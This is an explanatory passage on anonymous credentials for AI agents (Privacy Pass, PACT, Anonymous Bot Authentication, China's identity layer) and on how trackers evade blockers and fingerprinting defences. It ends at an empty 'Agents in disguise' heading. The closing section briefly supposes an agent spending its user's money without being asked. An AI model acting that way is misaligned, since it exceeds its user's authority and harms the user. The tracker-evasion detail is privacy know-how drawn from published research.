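The issuer saw 26 and 16, while the railway received 2 and 18. Even if the two compare records, they can't connect the numbers. If another agent had sent the issuer 31 that day, the token could also have come from that request. A blinding factor of 32 turns the message 2 into 31, since the cube of 32 leaves 43, and 2 × 43 = 86 leaves 31. There are 40 usable blinding factors modulo 55, and each turns the message 2 into a different blinded message, so any of 40 possible requests could have led to this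 token. Because the agent chose its blinding factor at random, all 40 are equally likely, and more computing power would not help the issuer rule any out.

The small numbers make the example easy to forge, because anyone can factor 55 into 5 and 11 and work out the secret exponent. Real RSA keys typically have a modulus of more than 600 digits, which no publicly known method can factor on today's computers. A forger could also start with a signature, such as 4, and cube it to get a matching message, in this case 9. Real systems prevent this by requiring messages to have a format that a forger has practically no chance of producing this way.

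### Limiting requests without names

A token can limit an agent's requests because the agent can spend it only once. The signed message is a long random number, which works like the serial number on a banknote. Suppose the issuer gives every registered agent 100 tokens a day and the railway asks for one with each fare search. The railway checks the signature, looks the number up in its list of spent tokens, and refuses the search if the number is already there. An agent that has used all its tokens has to wait until the next day. The issuer can change its key daily so that nobody can save up tokens for a large burst of searches.

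The issuer knows which agents collected tokens, but not where they used them. The railway knows how many searches it has served, but can't tell from the tokens whether two searches came from the same agent. The limit still applies to each agent separately, unlike a cap on the provider's total traffic.

How well the limit works depends on how carefully the issuer registers agents. A ticket tout who registers 50 agents gets 5,000 searches a day. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) acknowledges that a bot can collect several credentials if registration is cheap and the checks are weak. Agents can also trade allowances. If one uses only travel sites and another uses only news sites, they can swap their unused allowances without any website detecting anything unusual.

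### Privacy Pass

Privacy Pass is the most established system of this kind. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes its four parties. An attester checks something about the visitor, such as whether they have solved a CAPTCHA. An issuer that trusts the attester signs the tokens, the visitor's software stores them, and the website decides which issuers to accept.

The IETF has published the specifications for anonymous tokens, and Cloudflare has accepted the tokens since 2019. Cloudflare now handles billions of them a day, mainly for privacy relay services, which hide their users' IP addresses. The cryptography therefore works on a very large scale, but because most of this use comes from people, it shows little about how well tokens would control AI agents.

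Cloudflare describes several limits of the current design. An issuer can't cancel tokens it has already handed out, so if an agent receives 100 tokens and begins overloading a website after its second visit, the remaining tokens are still valid. Each token works only once, so an agent that makes thousands of requests needs thousands of tokens. Because websites can't trace a token, they can't tell an issuer that abusive visitors are using its tokens.

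Cloudflare is helping to develop two newer kinds of credential. With an Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential, an agent contacts the issuer once and can then prove many times that it is within its limit, without making the proofs linkable. An Anonymous Credit Token holds a balance. The agent spends part of it and receives the rest as a new token that nobody can link to the old one. A website that issues its own credit tokens can cut off an abusive visitor by not returning the balance.

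### Private Access Control Tokens

On 22 June 2026, Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a project with Shopify and the makers of Chrome, Firefox and Edge. Websites that have good evidence that a user is a real person would issue anonymous tokens. The user's browser could then show a token to another site so the user wouldn't have to solve a CAPTCHA. For example, a customer could use a token from a shop where they have held an account for years to skip the CAPTCHA on a railway's website, without either site learning about the other.

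PACT's effect on agents is less clear. Cloudflare describes the tokens as proof that a human is in the loop, while The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* describes them as proof that a visitor is either human or an authorised bot. An agent working in the user's own browser could presumably use the user's tokens. A cloud agent would need to get tokens from the user or its provider.

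*Cloudflare teams up with big browsers* (Claburn, 2026) reported that the companies had committed to developing PACT, a protocol they plan to submit for standardisation. The work has since led to a set of technical drafts called MoLE (Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements), which were in their first versions in July.

### Anonymous Bot Authentication

In July 2026, Eric Rescorla and Richard Barnes, an engineer at Cisco, proposed applying MoLE to automated visitors as an alternative to Web Bot Auth, the protocol for signed requests. The main roles in their proposal are an anchor and a moderator.

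The anchor vets the agent's operator. It might require a registered company, a domain name or a payment of $100, and it publishes its policy so that websites can decide whether to accept it. If the operator meets the policy, the anchor signs an endorsement that the agent can use at any number of websites.

The moderator works for the website. When the agent first visits the railway's site, it sends the railway's moderator a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof shows that the anchor has endorsed this agent and that the agent has not already used the endorsement there in the current period. The moderator then issues a credential with a usage limit, such as 100 searches, which the agent uses up as it makes requests. Zero-knowledge proofs take much more computing than checking a credential, so the agent makes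 only one per site in each period.

The moderator can recognise a repeated endorsement without knowing whose it is. The proof includes a code called a nullifier, which depends on the endorsement, the moderator's domain name and the current period. An agent that tries to collect a second credential from the railway on the same day has to send the same code, so the moderator refuses. At a newspaper's site the same agent produces a different code, so the two sites can't use the codes to link the visits.

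Anonymous Bot Authentication is the two engineers' own early-stage proposal, and it expires on 20 January 2027 unless they renew it. They warn that it has not yet had significant security analysis. They also found a possible gap in MoLE, whose nullifier does not seem to include the moderator's identity. If the identity is missing, an agent might be unable to reuse its endorsement at a second website.

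### What anonymity rules out

Rescorla and Barnes list several things that websites want and their system cannot provide. The table applies their analysis to the railway.

| What the railway wants | Can it do this? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cap each agent at 100 searches a day | Yes | The credential has a usage limit |
| Admit only agents run by registered companies | Yes | It can accept only anchors that check for this |
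| Show agents a simpler page than people get | Sometimes | It needs anchors that endorse only bots |
| Admit only agents on an allow list | No | All agents with the same anchor look alike |
| Ban agents on a deny list | No | It can't recognise a banned agent that returns |
| Audit which pages an agent opened | No | It can't link the agent's requests |

Allow lists, deny lists and audits all require the website to recognise an agent it has seen before. The system exists to prevent that, so better cryptography would not remove the conflict. Rescorla and Barnes deliberately left these uses out because they want to make it harder for websites to discriminate against individual bots.

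Specialised anchors can restore some of the missing control. A newspaper that wants to admit university researchers but not commercial copiers could accept only an anchor that vets universities. This works as an allow list for a whole category, but narrower categories give less anonymity. If 50 specialised anchors endorse 200 agents each, instead of one anchor endorsing all 10,000, every visit reveals which group the agent belongs to, which is about 5.6 bits of identifying information. An anchor that endorses a single university gives it no anonymity.

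A dishonest anchor could secretly shrink the anonymity set by signing each agent's endorsement with a different key. A website could also shrink it by changing which anchors it accepts and watching which visitors can still get in. Rescorla and Barnes suggest that systems for checking that everyone sees the same keys may help expose these tricks. Where several anchors apply equivalent rules, an agent could also prove that one of them endorsed it without revealing which.

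Anonymous tokens also make it harder for honest websites to detect attacks that are visible only as a pattern across many requests, such as credential stuffing, in which a program tries stolen passwords on one account after another. If a misbehaving agent stays within its limit, the railway can't tell the anchor which agent to investigate. It can reject the anchor, but that also blocks every other agent the anchor has endorsed. Rescorla and Barnes point out that websites can still use other evidence, such as IP addresses.

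### Decentralised, anonymous and accountable

In Cloudflare's view, a system for limiting requests can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but it can have only two of these properties at once.

Today's web is largely decentralised and anonymous. Anyone can visit a website without a central body's approval, and a blocked visitor can return with a new account and lose nothing. Logging in through another company, such as with a "Log in with" button, makes visitors accountable but reveals their activity to that company. A system that is both anonymous and accountable needs somebody to set and enforce rules. The closest precedent Cloudflare gives is the system of certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' encryption keys. These authorities work under shared rules and face consequences for breaking them, but websites are not anonymous in that system, and nothing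 equivalent exists for visitors.

The reasoning is that a penalty deters abuse only if the abuser loses something hard to replace. Unlike a person with a known name, an anonymous agent has no reputation to lose, only its credential. Somebody therefore has to make credentials scarce, and whoever does that has central power over the system.

This is a practical argument, not a mathematical proof, and the three properties come in degrees. Anonymous Bot Authentication allows many independent anchors, but Rescorla and Barnes want agents to need only a few credentials to visit most sites. That could mean a few anchors, or many that follow a few common policies. The second would be less centralised, but someone would still have to write the policies. Cloudflare itself wants all three properties. It considers decentralisation mandatory on the open web, but admits it does not yet fully know how to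 build a system that preserves decentralisation.

### China's sealed identity layer

Tokens do little for people whom an agent has already harmed. If an agent buys tickets with a stolen card, the railway can stop accepting its anchor's endorsements, but the cardholder cannot use the token to find out whom to sue. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that victims can get a remedy only if there is a reliable way to trace an action to a legal person, and that monitoring, reputation and preventive limits are useful additions but cannot replace this. The paper describes a Chinese national system that is meant to make such tracing possible without showing anyone's name to websites.

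China's police ministry, the Ministry of Public Security, first checks the user's identity, including with a face scan. It then sends a reference number for that person, without the name, to the State Information Center, a public institution under the country's economic planning agency. Any other organisation would receive a different number for the same person. The user registers each agent's public key with the Center, which issues a credential certifying that a verified person is behind the agent. When a website requires proof of this, the agent uses the credential to produce a new proof for each request, and the website keeps it as evidence.

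| Who | What they hold | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The person's name and reference number | Which agents the person runs |
| State Information Center | The reference number and the agents linked to it | The person's name |
| Website | The agent's identifier and proof of a verified person | The name and the reference number |

He and colleagues call this split-knowledge binding. To trace an agent, a legal authority first orders the Center to hand over the reference number and then orders the ministry to identify the person. A thief who breaks into one agency gets only half the link. A website has no name to sell or leak, and a court order against the website alone can't reveal one.

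The split between the two agencies in the Chinese system is institutional, so no technical barrier stops either from complying with an improper order. Both belong to the same state, and an authority that can compel both can identify anyone in the system. A cryptographic split might instead require three of five officials to combine their secret keys, without which nobody could compute a person's identity.

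He and his colleagues concede that the cryptographic version would resist abuse better. They explain that the ministry's existing service already returned reference numbers in place of names, and that the cryptographic version would have required rebuilding it. They also expect that the state would appoint the key holders anyway. They claim that using two agencies has the advantage that each order can leave a record in a separate place. But no oversight body can currently combine the two sets of records to check a complete trace, and the system does not notify the person the authority has identified.

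Companies and the Center can still learn a good deal about a user without knowing the user's name. Each agent has the same public identifier everywhere, so websites can pool their records of what it did. The Center can see which agents belong to the same unnamed person. Tracing an agent to a legal person may also identify the wrong person. A user needs only one face scan to register any number of agents, so a tout could pay a student to take the scan and register all of the tout's agents in the student's name.

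Together, these weaknesses suggest that the system makes the agent economy visible to the state and offers privacy only from businesses, a criticism that He and colleagues raise themselves. They reply that registration is currently voluntary and that the design is defensible only where courts credibly restrain the authority that does the tracing, but they decline to judge whether China meets that condition. They are also not neutral observers. Yifan He founded and runs a company that helped develop the system and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it, and most of his co-authors work for institutions involved in running it.

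Part of the system, apparently the ministry's half, is already in use. The Paypers' *China launches cyber ID system despite privacy concerns* reports that China launched an app on 15 July 2025 that lets people prove their identity online without disclosing their names. He and his colleagues wrote that the agent layer was working in internal tests and would open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. That quarter has ended, and news searches in English and Chinese turn up no report of a launch.

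Two other Chinese projects are easy to confuse with it. Xinhua's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026) reports that an agent identity network backed by a different government institute began a trial in Xiamen on 18 September, after an earlier one in Beijing. In July, more than 2,000 agents received identity codes under a new set of national standards, according to Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026).

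### Token issuers as gatekeepers

Anyone with a web domain can sign requests, and a website can judge the signer by its behaviour. An anonymous agent can't build a reputation with a website, so the website must rely on the token issuer's judgement. The anonymity that protects agents from websites therefore gives issuers power. An agent whose operator can't satisfy any widely accepted issuer may be unable to use much of the web.

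New issuers may struggle to compete. A website can reject an issuer after a bad experience, but Cloudflare notes that it has no way to give feedback on the quality of individual tokens. Websites will probably prefer a few issuers they already know, such as Cloudflare and the browser makers behind PACT.

The day after the PACT announcement, *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) objected that the system could concentrate trust in this way and also encourage token farming, in which people or programs collect tokens through genuine-looking accounts and sell them to bots. Websites can't trace a token back to its seller, so issuers have to stop the trade. The essay predicts that they will turn to hardware attestation, in which a device proves, usually with a key built in by its manufacturer, that it is genuine and runs approved software. It urges people to settle how the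 system will be governed, through the IETF's Privacy Pass group, before companies deploy it.

The essay compares this outcome to Web Environment Integrity, which Google engineers proposed in 2023 to help websites detect bots and fake advertising views. Under the proposal, a website could ask the browser for a verdict on the visitor's device and software, signed by a third party such as the maker of the operating system. Critics replied that websites would use the verdicts to refuse unusual browsers and operating systems, and perhaps browsers that block advertisements. The engineers had suggested withholding the verdict from a small share of visits so that websites could not require one, but this did not satisfy the critics. Mozilla and Brave opposed the proposal, and Google dropped it in November 2023 in favour of a narrower tool for media inside Android apps.

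A PACT token would show that some website trusts the user, whereas a Web Environment Integrity verdict concerned the device. In principle, someone could therefore use PACT with a browser they had written themselves. The essay warns that the system might change under pressure from token farming, and the original design does not rule out such a change. Apple's devices already use Privacy Pass with a form of attestation, so moving from proof of trust in the user to proof about the device would be a small technical step.

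Mozilla supports PACT, although it had opposed the earlier proposal. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argued in the announcement that automated traffic is already pushing websites towards paywalls, identity checks, CAPTCHAs and invasive tracking, and that a private token would be better for users than any of these. He made this argument before the essay appeared, so it is at most an indirect reply. His argument is a good reason to want an alternative to tracking, but it does not settle who may issue tokens or what would prevent issuers from demanding approved hardware.

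Cloudflare had addressed that risk more directly in April. It warned that a system for proving one fact anonymously can later be used to make people prove others, such as owning a recent device or holding an Apple or Google account. It still favoured building such a system, because websites already turn people away for using shared connections or refusing to log in. But it proposed as a test that anyone in the world should be able to build their own device and browser, use any operating system and still reach the web. Cloudflare said the work should stop if attestation by particular manufacturers became the only workable signal.

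How well Anonymous Bot Authentication would do on this test depends on its anchors. An anchor that requires a $100 fee would admit a hobbyist with a home-made agent, although the fee is a much greater obstacle in some countries than in others. An anchor that accepts only registered companies would exclude the hobbyist. China's identity layer would fail the test wherever websites required registration for entry, because a person whose face the ministry's scanner did not recognise could not register an agent.

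## Does user-side blocking hold when trackers adapt?

Signed requests and anonymous tokens are too new to have faced many determined opponents. User-side blocking has a longer record, at least against advertising trackers. Volunteers started EasyList in 2005, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking research, so trackers have had about twenty years to find ways around such lists. Researchers have measured the results many times, though mostly with automated browsers.

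### What filter lists achieved in 2016

In *Block Me If You Can* (2017), Merzdovnik, Huber and colleagues tested five popular blocking extensions. In May 2016 they opened three pages on each of 123,876 popular websites, using one copy of Firefox without a blocker and a separate copy for each extension. The table shows the percentage of sites on which the browser still contacted each company.

| Company | No blocker | Adblock Plus | Disconnect | Ghostery | Privacy Badger | uBlock Origin |
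|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97 | 93 | 80 | 66 | 93 | 69 |
| Facebook | 47 | 44 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 39 |
| Twitter | 24 | 21 | 6 | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| AOL | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A good blocklist could remove a large tracker almost completely, as Ghostery's did with Facebook. uBlock Origin left Facebook on 39% of sites, apparently because its lists allowed social widgets such as the Like button. Google's reach stayed high with every extension. Many sites load fonts and shared code from Google, and blocking those requests may break the page.

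The extensions did worse against small companies. A tracker that appears on only a few sites attracts few reports, so its address may never reach a list. Merzdovnik and colleagues point out that incomplete lists indirectly help small trackers by blocking their larger competitors.

All five extensions also missed some fingerprinting scripts. None had a rule for a script from CDN.net, although researchers had publicly identified it three years earlier. Another company, DoubleVerify, had renamed its fingerprinting files since an earlier study, perhaps to evade narrow rules. Even so, the files loaded on at most 78 pages with any of the extensions, compared with 4,118 without a blocker, presumably because the rules covered more than the exact file names.

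### Tracking from the website's own domain

Trackers have since found a more effective disguise that uses the domain name system (DNS), which translates domain names into IP addresses. A DNS entry called a CNAME record makes one name an alias for another. Suppose the railway creates the name `stats.railway.example` and makes it an alias for `railway.metrics.example`, which the tracking company owns. When the ticket page asks for a script from `stats.railway.example`, the DNS lookup directs the browser to the tracker's server.

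The rule `||metrics.example^$script,third-party` does not match the request. The request's address does not contain `metrics.example`, and the request goes to the page's own site, so it is not third-party. A list author can write a rule for the railway's alias, but would also need one for every other customer of the tracker, and any of them can pick a new name.

Dimova, Acar and colleagues (2021), in *The CNAME of the Game*, looked for 13 companies that track people this way. In October 2020 they found at least one on 9.98% of the 10,000 most popular websites, including some sites that loaded the tracker through a related site's alias. Over the previous 22 months, the number of popular sites using these companies grew by 21%, while the number using ordinary trackers fell by 3% for the best-known companies and 8% for smaller ones.

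Some of this growth was probably a response to blocking. The advertising company Criteo used the technique only on Safari users, whose browser strictly limits tracking. Websites that adopted the technique kept about as many ordinary trackers as before, which suggests that they wanted additional data, perhaps on people who block the usual scripts.

The disguise also created new privacy problems. A browser sends some of a website's cookies to all its subdomains, including one that secretly leads to a tracker. Dimova and colleagues found cookies leaking to the tracker on 95% of the sites with such a subdomain.

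Blockers adapted in turn. The Firefox version of uBlock Origin looks up where an alias leads and checks that name against its lists too. It blocked 8 of the 13 trackers, while the Chrome version blocked only 4 because Chrome does not let extensions do the lookup. The same blocker with similar lists can therefore give quite different protection, depending on what the browser's maker allows.

Server-side tracking can also defeat a blocker's alias lookup. The browser sends data to a server that the website controls, and that server passes the data on to the tracking company. *SST-Guard* (2026) examined a version of Google Analytics that works this way. About 21% of the domains used an alias, but the aliases led to general cloud hosting rather than to a known tracker. A blocker can't refuse all traffic to a large cloud provider without breaking many unrelated sites. It may still recognise the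 script that collects the data, but it can't observe or stop what the website's server does afterwards.

A tracker that moves to the website's domain can't use one cookie to follow a person across sites, because the browser does not send the railway's cookies to a newspaper's site. The tracker needs another link, such as an email address that the person enters on both sites, or a fingerprint. Successfully blocking third-party cookies may therefore have made fingerprinting more attractive.

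### Mixed scripts and stale rules

Blockers also work less well when a website merges tracking code with code the page needs. If the railway did this, blocking its fingerprinting script could disable its booking form.

*TrackerSift* (2021) measured how common such mixtures are on 100,000 websites. It classified whole domains as tracking, functional or mixed, then split the mixed ones into hostnames, scripts and methods (the functions inside a script). About 17% of domains were mixed, as were 48% of the hostnames, 6% of the scripts and 9% of the methods examined at the later stages. At the method level, it could classify 98% of all requests as either tracking or functional.

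Most tracking can therefore be separated from what the page needs, but not by an ordinary rule that matches an address. Someone has to write a replacement script that keeps the useful functions and leaves out the rest. *TrackerSift* could help generate these replacements automatically, though a website can stop them from working by reorganising its code.

Lists also fill up with rules that no longer do anything. Snyder, Vastel and Livshits (2020) studied this problem in EasyList, which had grown from several hundred rules to more than 60,000 in nine years. According to the summary in *Filter List Generation for Underserved Regions* (2019), 90.16% of its rules for blocking requests were not useful. Stale rules do not expose anyone to tracking, but they slow the blocker down, and a list's length is a poor measure of how much it protects. Some of the apparently useless rules may matter on pages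 that the researchers' crawler did not reach, such as those behind a login.

*Blocked or Broken?* (2022) cites a study by Alrizah and colleagues in which filter-list authors often took more than a month to respond when a tracker evaded a rule. If a tracker changes its address every 30 days and each new rule takes 35, every rule arrives five days after the tracker has left the address it blocks. Many regional lists are also less well maintained than lists for widely spoken languages, so protection depends partly on where the sites a person visits come from.

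### How much canvas fingerprinting blockers stop

In *Canvassing the Fingerprinters*, Luo, Ritter and colleagues (2025) tested blockers against canvas fingerprinting on the 20,000 most popular websites and 20,000 less popular ones. Of the popular sites that loaded in May 2025, 2,067 (12.7%) drew an image suitable for fingerprinting and read it back. The number fell to 1,948 with Adblock Plus installed and to 1,976 with uBlock Origin, reductions of about 6% and 4%.

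Missing rules were not the main reason for the poor result, since scripts whose addresses appeared on EasyList, EasyPrivacy or Disconnect's list had produced 45% of the images on popular sites. Blockers often make exceptions for files from a website's own domain to avoid breaking pages, and 49% of the popular sites that fingerprinted visitors served at least one fingerprinting script from their own domain. One Akamai script escaped blocking through such an exception even though an EasyList rule matches its address.

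These figures do not mean that 95% of advertising trackers get through. The most common script on popular sites was Akamai's, which is meant to detect bots. Luo and colleagues also found that no single test image appeared on more than 3% of popular sites, which limits how widely any one company could use it to follow people. They cite a 2016 study that found Google's trackers on more than 42% of all pages visited in Germany.

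The true amount of fingerprinting is probably higher, because the crawler opened only homepages and could not log in. *Beyond the Crawl* (2025) compared real people's browsing with an automated crawl of the same 14,900 websites. Its crawler missed 45% of the fingerprinting sites that the people encountered, the result that Gundelach and colleagues cite. Some scripts started only after a person did something on the page, so the crawler missed them even when it had a list of every page the people had opened. The crawler also found some scripts that the people had not encountered. It is hard to tell from crawls alone how much fingerprinting a blocker prevents in daily use.

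### When a false trait makes a browser rarer

A false trait that contradicts the true ones can make a browser easier to recognise, as with the browsers in Eckersley's study that claimed to be iPhones but had Flash. Suppose 70% of a website's visitors use Windows and 3% use Linux. A Linux user who reports Windows hopes to reduce the identifying information in that trait from about 5 bits to half a bit. But if the browser's fonts still show that it runs on Linux, and only 1 visitor in 10,000 reports Windows and has Linux fonts, that combination carries about 13 bits, which is more than the user would have revealed by reporting Linux.

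In 2018 Antoine Vastel and colleagues showed how easily a website can find such contradictions. Their program, FP-Scanner, deliberately triggered an error in the browser's script engine by having a function call itself endlessly. Firefox and Chrome give different error messages, so a browser that reports being Chrome but produces Firefox's message has a false User-Agent string. FP-Scanner also printed the code of the browser's drawing functions. If an extension has replaced these functions to add noise to images, its code appears instead of the original.

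FP-Scanner detected every altered fingerprint in a test of seven kinds of protection, including Brave's and Firefox's. A fingerprinting library popular at the time missed every alteration made by five of the seven. The experiment shows that websites can detect an altered fingerprint, but detection alone doesn't identify the visitor. A tracker that detects the noise Brave adds learns that the visitor is one of many Brave users, while a rare extension with an unusual flaw may single someone out.

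The Tor Project warns that inconsistent values can make a visitor look like a bot, and this can happen to users of its own browser. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024) describes rules that detect bots from such inconsistencies. The rules flagged Tor Browser because the time zone it reported did not match the location of its IP address, even though Tor's developers chose both features to protect users.

### Removing or ignoring the noise

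Brave, Firefox and Safari now add noise to canvas images. Trackers' simplest response is to leave the canvas out of the fingerprint. In Luo and colleagues' crawl, 45% of the sites that used canvas fingerprinting drew at least one image twice. If the two copies differ, the browser is adding new noise each time, and the most popular open-source fingerprinting library then ignores the canvas. This check misses noise that stays the same throughout a session, as Firefox's does.

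A script may also be able to subtract the noise. The Canvas Defender extension used to shift the colour values of every pixel by the same amounts. Suppose it added 3 to red, took 2 from green and added 5 to blue. A script could draw a grey square with all three values at 100, read back 103, 98 and 105, and subtract the differences from the real test image. Researchers found that a script could more easily read the amounts from code that the extension inserted into the page.

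A browser can prevent this trick by making the noise depend on a secret and on the image, so that a tracker can't use the grey square to work out the noise in another picture. Other attacks remain possible. *Breaking the Shield* (Nguyen and Vadrevu, 2025) tests and attacks current canvas defences, and Luo and colleagues cite it as evidence that trackers can get around noise unless developers implement it carefully.

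### Testing a commercial fingerprinting service

Most fingerprinting studies measure how many browsers are unique. In *Understanding Server-side Commercial Fingerprinting*, Luo, Ritter and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether a real company could recognise a returning browser. They became customers of Fingerprint Pro, the leading commercial service, and installed it on their own website.

A simple fingerprinting script combines a browser's traits into one code, so a change in any trait produces a completely different code. Fingerprint Pro sends the traits to its servers, which can look for a close match among earlier visitors and also use cookies and IP addresses. The researchers changed 26 traits one at a time, clearing cookies between visits. The service still gave the browser the same identifier after 13 of the changes, including those to the canvas image, the list of fonts and the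 audio output, which many privacy tools alter.

The service did give the browser a new identifier after changes to some less studied traits, such as colour depth and the number of processor cores. The researchers suspect that the company puts less weight on the canvas because so many tools add noise to it. When they kept the service's cookies, the identifier stayed the same even after they changed the browser, the operating system and the IP address.

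They then tested popular defences, again without cookies. All worked against the company's free library, which uses exact matching, but several failed against the paid service.

| Defence | Did the service link the visits from one IP address? | Did it link them when the user added a VPN? |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox in Strict mode | Yes | No |
| Brave | Yes | No |
| Extensions that alter or block canvas images | Yes | No |
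| Extensions that alter only fonts, audio or 3D graphics | Yes | Yes |
| Firefox with its optional "resist fingerprinting" setting | No | No |
| Tor Browser | No | No |

Tor Browser also changes the IP address by itself. Extensions that switched the User-Agent string to another browser or operating system also prevented the link, but the service flagged the result as tampering.

This is strong evidence that moderate browser defences are not enough when the IP address stays the same, as it often does for long periods at home. It is weaker evidence about how long a company could follow someone, because in the tests that changed one trait at a time, the second visit came immediately after the first. The tests also covered only one company's service, which may use methods that others do not.

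The service's tolerance for changes also leads to mistakes. The researchers invented 1,000 Mac fingerprints and 1,000 Windows fingerprints, no two of which matched exactly. The service gave a unique identifier to only 66.7% of the Mac fingerprints and 76.2% of the Windows ones, and treated each of the rest as belonging to the same visitor as at least one other fingerprint. An advertiser may accept such errors more readily than a bank would.

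The test also helps interpret Mozilla's estimate that its newer protections cut the share of users with a unique fingerprint by almost half. If 60% of users had been unique before, for example, a little over 30% would still be unique. And a user who shares a fingerprint with a thousand others worldwide may be the only one with it on their home network. The researchers' description of Strict mode does not mention the coarser processor and touchscreen values that Firefox had added by November 2025, so current versions may do better. But a coarse value stays the same between visits, so it protects people only if enough others share it.

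### Fingerprinting in advertising

A company's ability to recognise a browser does not show that advertisers use fingerprints to follow people. In *The First Early Evidence of the Use of Browser Fingerprinting*, Liu and Wu (2024) looked for signs of this with FPTrace, a system that changed a browser's fingerprint and recorded how advertising changed in response.

After the change, advertisers bid different amounts to show an advertisement, and the number of recorded HTTP exchanges fell. Liu and Wu interpret this as strong evidence of tracking and targeting. They also found that fingerprinting could continue after a user opted out under European or Californian privacy law.

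Different bids alone would not prove that anyone recognised the user. An advertiser might pay more for any visitor with an expensive computer, and changing the fingerprint can change what computer the visitor appears to have. The fall in recorded exchanges is somewhat better evidence of tracking, since companies may exchange less data about a visitor they don't recognise. The study makes it likely that fingerprints influence advertising, but it does not show how many people advertisers track.

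In 2019, Google said that fingerprinting subverts user choice and is wrong. In December 2024, it announced that from 16 February 2025 it would no longer prohibit companies that use its advertising products from fingerprinting. Google argued that people now see advertisements on more kinds of device, such as internet-connected televisions, and that newer privacy technologies allow companies to use data more safely.

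The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, called the change "irresponsible". It said fingerprinting reduces people's choice and control, and that businesses still have to follow data protection law whatever Google permits. But companies lost a commercial reason to obey that law, because they no longer risked breaking Google's terms. If Liu and Wu are right that fingerprinting can continue after an opt-out, people have good reason to want protection that does not depend on a company's cooperation.

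### Broken pages

Browser makers could stop much more fingerprinting if they were willing to break more websites. Tor Browser did well in the commercial test partly because it restricts many functions that scripts use, and it has a reputation for breaking sites. Merzdovnik and colleagues' study tested Privacy Badger, which learns what to block by observing trackers, and found that 28.6% of sites failed to load completely, compared with 13.9% without a blocker. The four extensions that used lists reduced failures to between 6% and 11%, probably because the browser had fewer files to fetch. These figures count only timeouts, so they leave out pages that loaded but did not work properly.

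In a description of the talk *Detect, Deny, Degrade*, Ritter, who works on Firefox's defences, says the hardest part of anti-fingerprinting is avoiding, and even detecting, page failures that produce no error message. If a railway's booking form silently rejects a date, the customer may blame the railway or switch browsers, and the browser's developers may never learn that their protection caused the problem.

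On a site where browser developers compare images from tests, Firefox added different noise to each of two images, and the site's comparison tool highlighted the noise as if the images differed. Mozilla exempted the site because it trusted the operators not to track anyone. The exemption fixed that page, but developers can't examine every website that uses images in a similar way.

Websites can also refuse people who use blockers. *Who Filters the Filters* (2018) cites a study that found 8.7% of popular sites had at some time used scripts to detect ad blockers. A user who is refused has to turn the blocker off, find a way around the script or leave.

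### The case for partial protection

Defenders of these measures accept that a determined tracker can get around many of them. In a public bug report, a user posted a page that they said could recover the original canvas pixels in Firefox, and asked Mozilla to improve the noise or remove it. A Mozilla developer questioned the demonstration but agreed that such attacks are possible. The developer mainly argued that the noise still has considerable value if it misleads the scripts that companies actually use. The developer knew of no such script that had bypassed Firefox's noise, though some detected and ignored the noise in Brave and Safari.

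Even a tracker that ignores noisy images loses information. In the earlier example of a website with 5 million visitors, an 18-bit fingerprint left a group of about 19 people, and the canvas supplied 10 of those bits. Without the canvas, the group grows to about 19,500. The tracker can recover some of the information from the fact that a browser adds noise, and may recover much more from an IP address, but it now depends on additional evidence that the user may be able to change.

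Evasion can also require money and effort from trackers and websites. Each website that hides a tracker behind an alias has to set up a DNS record, and Dimova and colleagues found the technique on fewer than 1% of the least popular sites they examined. This may be because small sites gain less from it. TraceDock, which specialises in getting around anti-tracking measures, charged from €49 a month, a price that alone would not deter many businesses. Blocking probably discourages casual tracking more than tracking by large companies that earn a lot from each visitor.

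Merzdovnik and colleagues found Ghostery the most effective extension in their test, but they cite a usability study in which only one in five participants managed to turn on its blocking. This finding supports the argument for turning protection on by default, though default protection can take a long time to arrive. According to PPC Land, in 2013 Tor Browser began asking permission before a page could read a canvas image, and Firefox added the same prompt as an optional setting in January 2018. Firefox extended its canvas noise to all users only in 2026.

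### Measuring real users

The available studies do not establish how often a tracker can correctly link two visits by an ordinary user with default browser settings. Crawls count fingerprinting scripts but do not show whether those scripts recognise anyone. Estimates of uniqueness leave out IP addresses and cookies, and tests with invented fingerprints leave out changes to real computers over time.

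To measure this, researchers could recruit several thousand volunteers who use Chrome, Safari, Firefox or Brave with default settings. The volunteers would visit test pages containing several commercial fingerprinting services, then return after a day, a week and a month, with and without their old cookies. Because the researchers would know who made each visit, they could calculate the share of return visits that each service linked correctly and how often it confused two people.

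The intervals matter because browsers change. Luo and colleagues cite work by Vastel's group in which 45% of fingerprints changed within a day, although an algorithm could still follow many users for more than 50 days. The volunteers would also need to connect from homes, offices and mobile networks, since an IP address that one household uses helps a tracker much more than one that thousands of phones share.

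*SoK* calls for a reproducible way to measure how well people's defences work in combination, and such a panel could provide one. It would be difficult to run because outside researchers can't use the huge databases of real fingerprints held by companies such as Fingerprint Pro, and Luo and colleagues warn that an open database would create its own privacy risks.

Researchers could repeat the measurement after each major browser release and compare people whose protection had improved with people whose browser had not changed. A large fall in correct links among the first group would be good evidence that stronger defaults work. If the services kept linking just as many people by relying more on IP addresses, browser makers would have to hide those addresses too.

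## Do the lessons from tracking apply to agents?

Browser makers have learned from dealing with trackers that faking a trait can make a browser easier to recognise, that trackers turn to other evidence when one trait becomes unreliable, and that address lists need constant maintenance. These lessons mostly apply to AI agents too. But an address list is much less effective at controlling an agent than at stopping a tracker, because the harm an agent can do depends on its actions as well as on the sites it visits.

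Disguising an agent as a person hides it from the website it is using rather than from trackers. This makes it harder for websites to control agents but doesn't help users control them, since an agent that no website can recognise may still spend its user's money without being asked.

### Agents in disguise

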